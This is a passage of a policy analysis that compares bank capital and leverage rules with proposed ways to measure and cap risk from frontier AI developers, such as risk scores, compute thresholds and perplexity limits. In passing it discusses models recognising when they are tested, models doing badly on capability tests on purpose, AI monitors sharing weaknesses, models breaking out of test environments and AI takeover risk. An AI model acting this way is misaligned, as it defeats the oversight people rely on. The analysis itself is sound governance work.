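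Stephen Miran, a Federal Reserve governor, nevertheless favours considering a permanent exemption. He notes that other rules already make banks hold these assets so that they have cash available (Miran, 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*). Another governor, Michael Barr, fears a "slippery slope" in which other countries would then exempt their own government debt (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal by Governor Michael S. Barr*).

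A leverage ratio also uses the same capital figure as the risk-based ratio, so it cannot correct an error in that figure. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite research by Huizinga and Laeven showing that American banks overvalued mortgage securities and other property-related assets during the crisis, which inflated both ratios.

Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest recent case of a leverage ratio missing losses. Its parent company reported a leverage ratio of about 8% and a common equity tier 1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, both far above the minimums. But the bank had classified most of its bonds as held to maturity, so its reported capital left out most of the bonds' losses from rising interest rates. Customers began to withdraw their deposits, many of which exceeded the insurance limit, and the bank failed in March 2023. A higher leverage requirement would have helped only if it had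 been high enough to cover the unreported losses, which Admati and Hellwig estimate exceeded 8% of the bank's assets.

The 2026 proposals would fix part of this. Banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would have to count gains and losses on bonds classified as available for sale in their capital, with five years to adjust. A Federal Reserve (2026) statement presents this as a lesson from the bank failures of 2023. But banks could still leave out losses on held-to-maturity bonds, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's loss.

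### The United States lowers its backstop

The largest American banks used to need leverage ratios well above the 3% Basel minimum. A holding company needed more than 5% to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and its insured banks needed 6% to count as well capitalized. In November 2025 regulators replaced these fixed figures with a formula. Holding companies now need 3% plus half of one version of their surcharge, so a company with a 2% surcharge needs 4%. Their insured banks follow the same formula but never need more than 4%. The rule took effect on April 1, 2026, though banks could adopt it from January.

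Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) explain the change in *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, a Federal Reserve staff memo. The leverage ratio had often become the requirement that decided how much capital a bank needed. At 5%, a bank needs $5 of capital whether it holds $100 of Treasuries or lends $100 to a struggling company, and the loan pays more. Banks therefore had less reason to trade Treasuries, even though the wider financial system depends on that market.

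The effect on required capital depends on where one looks:

| | Cut in required tier 1 capital | Share of the previous requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Holding companies | $13 billion | 1.4% |
| Their banks | $219 billion | 28% |

The cut for holding companies is small because their risk-based requirements still apply. Almost all the capital therefore has to stay in the group, and the staff describe the change as letting groups move it between subsidiaries more freely. They also admit that banks could borrow more to buy assets whose risks the weights don't fully capture, such as bonds with a weight of zero that "may not be entirely risk-free".

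Barr (2025) voted against the change and explains why in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*. He points out that capital elsewhere in a group may not reach a failing bank, and that Silicon Valley Bank's parent did not rescue it. The rule frees capital mainly in the banks, but the groups trade Treasuries mainly through separate broker-dealers. Barr expects the groups to use the freed capital for more profitable business or for payments to shareholders. Another governor, Lisa Cook, also opposed the rule, because it cut too much capital at the insured banks (Cook (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*).

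Barr's other objection is close to Blum's argument. With a lower leverage requirement, a bank gains more by reducing its risk-weighted assets, and Barr notes that the biggest banks have recently been reducing theirs relative to total assets. The new formula alone lowered the holding companies' leverage requirement by about $209 billion, but the risk-based rules limited the actual reduction in required capital to $13 billion. If the banks or their regulators lower the risk-based requirements, the banks can use more of the $209 billion reduction.

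The regulators could have made the leverage ratio a backstop without lowering it. One commenter on the proposal suggested raising risk-based requirements instead, which would also have given banks less reason to prefer risky assets and would have added capital.

### The 2026 proposals

Four months later, the regulators proposed lower risk-based requirements. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026), in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, estimate these changes in the common equity tier 1 that the largest and most international banks must have:

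| Change | Effect on required capital |
|---|---|
| New calculation of risk-weighted assets | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the biggest banks | −3.8% |
| Stress test: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress test: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

The stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession, and the result adds to its capital requirement. The cuts are larger for smaller banks, at 5.2% for those with more than $100 billion in assets and 7.8% for those with less.

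One American proposal would go further against gaming than Basel does by ending the largest banks' use of internal models for credit risk. These banks would instead calculate one set of risk-weighted assets with more detailed standard weights, which the staff consider simpler, more consistent and more robust than the models. A gap between estimated and actual defaults like the one in Germany could not then reduce a bank's capital requirement, though banks could still look for assets whose standard weights are too low.

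Banks would keep using their models for trading risk, but the proposal drops the output floor there. Barr (2026) writes in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* that the American version would instead cap the trading requirement at the result of the standard calculation. If the standard method gave 10, a bank whose model gave 6 would need 6, and a bank whose model gave 12 would need 10. The requirement would always be the lower of the two figures, whereas a backstop would set a minimum.

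The staff argue that the proposals keep the main reforms made after the financial crisis. Large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion. The staff think some requirements have been too high for ordinary lending and may have pushed mortgage business out of banks. They also say that the new rules and the stress test would otherwise make banks hold capital twice against the same trading and operational risks, and that the combined requirement for those risks would hardly change. Barr disagrees, and calculates that the changes for trading risk and to the stress test would together lower the largest banks' overall requirements by 5.8%.

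Barr counts more than 20 significant departures from Basel that weaken the rules, and warns of a "race to the bottom" if other countries follow. Barr also objects to replacing the two calculations of risk-weighted assets that the largest banks now make with a single one, because the two methods can pick up different risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, the main Basel proposal of 2023 would have raised required capital by 9% at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. Its 2026 replacement adds 1.6% at the largest banks, but cuts elsewhere outweigh that increase.

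The 2025 leverage rule makes the newly proposed cuts to capital requirements deeper, because the old leverage ratio would have prevented part of the fall. Together, the rule and the proposals would reduce the largest banks' tier 1 requirement by 6%, or $60 billion. By Barr's figures, the proposals would lower the requirement by 0.6 percentage points more for the biggest holding companies, and 2.3 points more for the largest banks, than they would have under the old rule.

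The Federal Reserve finalised its stress test changes on September 30, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The three capital proposals had not yet received a final vote at the start of December.

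## Can an AI developer's risk be measured well enough to set a requirement by it?

A bank's risk weights are based on outcomes that people can count, such as how many borrowers defaulted and how much the bank lost when they did. A risk-based rule for AI developers would need a figure to replace the risk weight. The fullest attempt to supply one is Mehta's scheme of July 2026, which scores the frontier models that developers use inside their own companies. Mehta starts with internal use because companies often run their most capable models internally first.

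Mehta calls the result a "buffer", but it contains no money. If a model scored badly, the company would face limits on what it could do with the model and would need more testing and more independent audits. The scheme would serve two purposes of bank capital, restraining growth and forcing early action, but would not provide money to compensate victims. It would begin as a voluntary pilot that legislators could later make compulsory.

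### Three scores

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developer did not intend:

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

$C$ is the compute used to train the model, measured in operations. $A$ is autonomy and $R$ is reach, each scored from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it matches the most autonomous system seen so far in the industry, and 1 for reach if it matches the most widely deployed. Because the formula multiplies the three, a very capable model sealed off from other systems would score close to zero. Its reach could grow quickly once someone connected it, so Mehta would set a minimum reach score for the most capable models and rescore a model whenever its reach changed.

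Because autonomy ratings are relative to the frontier, a model's ECAR can fall even though the model hasn't changed. If a rival builds a system so autonomous that a model once rated 0.70 now rates 0.50, the older model's ECAR falls by 29%. A bank's mortgages, by contrast, don't get a lower risk weight because another bank has made worse ones. Mehta thinks the relative measure suits a scheme meant to monitor the whole industry, but unless the regulator also moves the thresholds, older models will face lighter requirements each time the frontier advances.

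Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

$$\text{CRTH} = \sum_i h_i \times \iota_i \times \alpha_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the number of hours worked by a group of testers, $\iota_i$ is a weight for their independence from the developer, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight for their access to the model. Testers who can examine its internals get an access weight of 1.0, and those who can only send it questions get 0.2.

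The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint when testers put it under pressure or give it long tasks.

ECAR is most like the amount lent in the Basel formula for loans, because it describes how much is exposed if things go wrong. ARS comes closest to the probability of default, but it is not a probability, so a score of 0.62 does not mean a 38% chance of failure. Mehta compares each of the three scores with its own threshold and does not combine them in a formula.

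### Model X

Mehta works through a hypothetical case in which about 400 researchers at a large developer use a model as an agent. The model has many tools and persistent memory. It is not allowed to release code by itself, but it can write to an automated pipeline whose output feeds the company's production systems.

| Input | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | – |
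| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 |

The best estimates give one score, and the upper ends of the ranges give a more cautious one:

$$3\times10^{26} \times 0.70 \times 0.15 = 3.15\times10^{25} \qquad\qquad 3\times10^{26} \times 0.85 \times 0.25 \approx 6.4\times10^{25}$$

Mehta's strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, and the tier is set by the cautious score. The range for autonomy is wide because the developer disclosed only part of what the model's tools can do. A developer that discloses less therefore gets a worse score, which gives developers a good reason to disclose more.

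The testing record looks long until the weights are applied.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.62, because it behaves less well on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. It therefore loses its access to the pipeline until an independent auditor checks the arrangement, and it may write only to an approved list of other systems. The company may not give it more users or tools, and outside evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

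These restrictions would matter to a developer in a race. But, as Mehta stresses, every threshold in the example is illustrative, and so are the access weights. No evidence yet connects 5 × 10²⁵ with any particular level of danger.

The testing requirement also looks easy to meet. Model X is 412 weighted hours short, which the developer's own team could make up with 1,373 more hours of testing, or about nine months' work for one person. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating old tests, but the score would still measure effort rather than what the testers found. Human hours may also become a poor measure of effort. Anthropic's published safety goals include an attack-testing method, probably heavily automated, that would outperform the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties.

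### Who fills in the numbers?

The developer knows best what a model can reach and how much compute went into it. Small changes in these inputs would make a large difference. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Mehta's figure | Changed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper end of reach | 0.25 | 0.19 | ECAR of 4.8 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier |
| Upper end of autonomy | 0.85 | 0.66 | ECAR just under 5 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier |
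| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | ECAR of 4.9 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier |
| Independence of the developer's own testers | 0.3 | 0.65 | 1,008 weighted hours, enough for the strictest tier |

Lowering the reach figure would reduce the developer's ECAR and also move Model X out of the strictest tier, so the model would no longer have to meet that tier's minimums of 1,000 hours and 0.75. Mehta argues that a developer can't avoid restrictions by testing too little, because poor test scores add more of them. That protection is weaker if the developer can first move the model to a lower tier, because Mehta gives no minimums for lower tiers.

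None of this requires lying. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 400 researchers and one pipeline amount to a reach of 0.19 or 0.25. Similarly, each choice in a bank's model can be defensible even when the total comes out too low.

Mehta regards gaming as the scheme's most important structural weakness and proposes three remedies based on Basel's:

- Standard tables would tell any trained evaluator how to rate autonomy and reach.
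- Developers would publish their own score next to the standard one, so that outsiders could see the gap.
- Independent auditors could check the ratings, with penalties for serious misreporting.

The tables would help most with disagreements in good faith. They are meant to work like the output floor, but a bank's standard weights depend on facts that are fairly easy to establish, such as whether a loan is a mortgage. To rate reach, an evaluator would still depend on the developer to say which systems read the pipeline's output. Publishing two scores has the same limit if both are based on the developer's description.

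Penalties for understating risk would also be hard to impose. When a bank understates its trading risk, its losses soon exceed the estimate. An auditor who thought an AI developer's estimate of 0.19 should have been 0.25 would usually have no event to cite as evidence.

Changes in the scores might be more reliable than their levels. If every developer understated its ECAR by a fifth, the growth rate would still be right. Mehta would use that growth rate, along with test results, in a Capability Surge Index that would signal to regulators when to tighten requirements across the industry. But the most autonomous system always scores 1, so an advance in autonomy at the frontier would not raise its ECAR. The index would have to detect such advances from its other inputs.

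Mehta worries that the scores could give false assurance, so he proposes testing them in a pilot. Exercises would stage events such as the theft of a model, then measure how fast people responded and how well they reported it. These could show whether the reporting system works, but not whether a model scoring 6 × 10²⁵ is more dangerous than one scoring 3 × 10²⁵. It is easier to accept Mehta's more modest claim that developers would have to write their estimates down, connect them to specific restrictions and let outsiders review them.

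### Safety frameworks as internal models

Frontier developers already assess their own risk under published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model with those capabilities should have. A framework serves much the same purpose as a bank's internal risk model, but with fewer outside checks.

| | Bank with an internal model | Developer with a safety framework |
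|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Regulators | The developer |
| Who runs the test? | The bank | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| Who must approve the method? | The supervisor | Usually nobody outside the company |
| Who can change the rule? | Regulators | The developer |
| What exposes a mistake? | Defaults and trading losses | Incidents and outside reviews |

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. But no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, though it gives no details there.

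Anthropic's changes are the easiest to follow because the company keeps a public log of them (Anthropic, 2026). A company that published less might look more consistent than Anthropic without being so.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard must withstand | A minor revision |
| February 2026 | Replaced firm commitments with public goals and regular risk reports | Unclear thresholds, immature tests, the political climate, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone |
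| April 2026 | Defined its AI research threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |

The timing of the first change looks suspicious because Anthropic first put that security standard into effect the same month. The April change probably made the threshold harder to reach than it would have been under the other reading, because AI progress depends on compute as well as on researchers' productivity. Anthropic says it had always meant the harder threshold.

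The reasons for the February rewrite are more substantial. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time a trial finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had also admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

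When the evidence fits both answers, the result depends on who makes the judgement, and here that is the company waiting to release the product. A bank supervisor would recognise this problem. Anthropic says it introduced the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, considers it better for the company to admit constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't keep. GovAI also notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

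Researchers compared two German banks' estimates for the same borrower and found that banks were understating risk. AI has few such comparisons. One came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

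Days later, on November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The second statement is hard to read as gaming, since a company trying to look safe would have waited. But it appeared in a prospectus, where misleading investors can be expensive, and the February rewrite had probably reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold.

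Most of these assessments are in words. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents (SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026)). The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) use similar terms, including "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". A reader can learn from such words which way the company thinks the risk is moving. But no one can use them to set a requirement until someone decides how much stricter it should be at "low" than at "very low", and a developer would then have a reason to argue over each word.

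Self-assessment can also fail because the company doesn't know what its own systems are doing. The August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. A better test of the model would not have revealed the problem, because the fault lay in the safeguards around it. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. Good behaviour in tests may therefore not carry over to real use.

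Outside reviewers can correct some of this if they have enough access and independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review, METR saw much more and could say whether Anthropic had removed anything.

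The embedded evaluators Anthropic had planned have since started work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators of this kind. For now the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

### No record of losses

Banks had records of millions of loans and still underestimated how often their safest-looking borrowers would default. No comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, because none has happened on the scale that a capital-like rule is meant to cover.

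A clean record is weak evidence of how likely a rare event is. Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe, which makes 20 developer-years. If the true chance was 2% a year for each developer, as for the invented developer in the earlier examples, the record would be clean 67% of the time. If the safety programme had halved the chance to 1%, it would be clean 82% of the time. Those percentages are too close for the record to show whether the programme worked. Even with a yearly chance of 14%, the record would be clean about one time in 20. These figures also count all 20 developer-years equally, though a model from four years ago is poor evidence about today's.

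When there is no record of losses, engineers usually estimate the risk of a disaster by breaking the disaster into steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for AI. An analyst first sets out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, such as a model helping an attacker and the attack then succeeding. The analyst then estimates the likelihood and severity of each step, using tests, incidents and the judgement of experts whose past accuracy is known.

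Most published work is far from measuring a developer's risk well enough to set a requirement by it. Developers mainly measure what their models can do, which Touzet and colleagues regard as an input to a risk estimate. A test may show that a model can explain how to make a pathogen, but the risk also depends on who wants to make one, what else they need and who might stop them. Mehta's ECAR also leaves out the probability of harm, as would the Catastrophic Risk Index proposed for AI bonds if it rated only safety practices.

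Errors multiply along a chain of estimates. If a scenario has five steps and the analyst's estimate for each is too low by a factor of two, the final probability is too low by a factor of 32. The steps may also be connected, and Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend to overlook this. Suppose a company has two safeguards and each fails 1% of the time. Both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but one time in 100 if the same weakness defeats both. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, so a shared weakness is a realistic worry. The rating agencies similarly underestimated the chance that mortgages would default together.

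A supervisor approving a bank's model can at least compare it with accepted practice, but an AI regulator asked to approve a developer's risk model would have little to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and concludes that some emerging practices may undermine established methods.

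Smaller incidents could supply some of the missing data. A developer could predict how often its models would break out of test environments, and a regulator could count how often they did, as bank supervisors count trading losses that exceed a bank's estimate. This would test the developer's honesty and skill. It would be weaker evidence about catastrophe, which might happen in a different way, and it would rely on the developer to report incidents that counted against it.

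Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against some unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet give many such guarantees. Training produces a model's inner workings without anyone designing them part by part, so inspectors have no blueprint to check.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

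The AI Futures Project would regulate risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the period ahead, and the government would average their estimates. A company could operate only while its average stayed below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

The 1% comes from the example behind Gan's model, with its 18 months at full speed and 75% chance of an AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spreading that 40% evenly over three companies and 18 months gives a monthly risk $r$ for each company:

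$$1 - (1-r)^{3 \times 18} = 0.40 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r \approx 0.9\%$$

The group calls this enormously high. American aviation rules allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and the accident could end human control over the future.

A monthly ceiling also doesn't limit the total risk. If companies slowed down to comply, and the dangerous period lasted 30 months instead of 18, three companies each at exactly 1% a month would together run a risk of about 60%. The regulator would have to lower the ceiling as the period grew longer, or limit the total directly.

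The idea is attractive because a company could use any method that made its models safer. It might choose a training method that needed ten times as much compute but produced models people could understand better. That choice would give the company more room to continue under a ceiling, but not under a fixed safety share.

But the result would depend heavily on who made the estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company must stop. Without the most pessimistic assessor, the average is 0.3% and the company can carry on. Events would probably not show in time which assessor was right.

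The AI Futures Project offers its figures only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of development and the difficulty of controlling AI. It expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates, and doubts that an institution could easily resist. A government could also press assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that a judgement about risk was biased. The assessors would also need to agree on what counts as a takeover. Defining it by an early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's data centre, would leave more time to act than defining it by a number of deaths, but an early sign is harder to specify.

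The practice doesn't exist yet either. A ceiling would require numerical estimates of risk, and the group notes that METR's earlier report on risks across several developers gave none. The group considers a well-run ceiling the best of its four options, but would introduce it last, after simpler rules that don't require estimating the probability of catastrophe.

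## What simple measure could back up a risk-based one for AI?

A model's scores for autonomy and reach depend largely on what its developer discloses, so a risk-based rule for AI would need a backstop like the leverage ratio for banks. Total exposure works as a backstop for banks because it comes from their accounts, not their risk models. A bank with more exposure can usually lose more, and it has few ways to report less exposure without shrinking. A backstop for AI must likewise be something outsiders can measure without relying on the developer's judgement. It must also grow at least roughly with the harm a model could do and be hard to evade.

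### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then meet the Act's testing and reporting requirements and protect the model from theft. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. All these thresholds rely on scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute tend to perform better.

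Compute is fairly easy to count because it takes physical machines. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training Mehta's hypothetical Model X, which took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would occupy 100,000 such chips for about 87 days. Without knowing anything about the model, an auditor could work out the most compute a developer could have used from how many chips it had and for how long.

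The link between compute and harm is weaker. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said the rules had not covered the Hugging Face break-in because they relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone.

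The disclosure alarmed people who had hoped to control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, so Anthropic had not simply left that stage out. In reply, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that methods discovered in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If so, training an equally capable model would now take 10²⁶ operations instead of 3 × 10²⁶, and any fixed threshold would cover fewer dangerous models each year.

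Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the change to bring in more models from Anthropic than from most other companies. A lower threshold would still be all or nothing. A developer that stopped just short of it would face no extra requirements, whereas a bank's leverage requirement rises with every dollar of assets.

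### Four ways around a compute threshold

Developers can also get more capability from the compute that counts toward a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four gaps in the American and European rules of the time and suggest a fix for each.

| Gap | What the developer does | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a model to just below the threshold, then trains it further on new data | Count the extra training once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
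| Reuse of other models | Uses an existing model to teach a new one | Assume this saved up to about nine-tenths of the compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it, instead of starting again | Assume this saved 20–76% of the compute |
| Heavier use at run time | Lets a model trained with less compute do more work on each answer | Take run-time compute into account |

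A developer facing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ and fine-tune it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The total is above the threshold, but the since-revoked US executive order that Pistillo and Villalobos examined was unclear on whether fine-tuning counted. Their 15% figure comes from a finding that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original compute raised a language model's performance by about 2%. California's current law is simpler because it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from the start.

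The corrections for reuse and expansion would multiply the developer's figure. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and taught by an older model could count as 2 × 10²⁶. With the largest correction for expansion, 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 10²⁶.

Run-time compute is the hardest to include. Using 100 to 1,000 times more of it than is efficient can usually make up for a cut of about 99% in training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more can make up for a cut of 99.9% or more. The developer would pay for the extra compute on every answer, which would be ruinous for a popular chatbot but might be worthwhile for a few valuable tasks, possibly including a cyberattack.

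These repairs make the measure less simple. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. A developer whose model had learned from another would argue that this saved half the compute, not nine-tenths, and the regulator would again have to judge something like a risk weight. A cruder alternative is to add up all the compute that went into a model and its predecessors, including any model that taught it. This would need no estimate of savings, but it would miss some savings, and a regulator might not know that a developer had learned from a rival's model.

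### Money, chips and test scores

Other simple measures avoid some of these problems.

| Measure | Can an outsider count it? | Does it grow with possible harm? | How could a developer lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Poorly: an unreleased model earns nothing | Cut prices or delay sales |
| Yearly research spending | Yes, though companies choose what to call research | Loosely | Relabel costs, or move work to a partner |
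| Total compute used | Yes, from chips, electricity and rental bills | Loosely: much of it serves customers | Use machines that the count misses |
| Score on a capability index | Only with access to the model | Best of the four | Make the model do worse on the tests |

Spending and revenue are most useful for deciding which companies a rule should cover. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. California's current law reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Such tests spare small companies, but a cheaper training method can bring a dangerous model below a cost threshold. Research spending is also an imprecise measure, because at Google or Meta it covers much besides frontier AI.

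Total compute has an advantage over training compute because fine-tuning, reuse, expansion and run-time work all use chips, so a developer can't lower the total by shifting from one to another. The count must cover the chips a company uses, including those it rents, because Anthropic rents much of its compute. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic should therefore count towards Anthropic's total and not Google's. Even then, a company with many customers would look more dangerous than one that used half as many chips entirely for research. The compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose could separate research from serving customers, but someone would have to classify the work.

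A capability index such as Epoch's measures what a model can do, however little compute it took to train. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and someone must keep adding harder tests as models improve. An early draft of California's vetoed bill combined compute and capability by covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That threshold, which the final version dropped, would have kept up with better algorithms but led to arguments over which models were equivalent.

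### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a measure that lies between compute and test scores. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it then predicts text it has not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

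If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results on November 22. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so developers could use perplexity to compare their progress. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68–0.70. By the formula above, that is a perplexity of about 2.0, compared with about 2.5 for the 2024 model GPT-4o. Pachocki wants developers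 to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Shared limits would stop cautious companies from falling behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain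 in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but a bank regulator could not enforce a capital ratio without a specified number.

One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

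### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, and that developers could easily game it.

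Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The figures below are from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), and the scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

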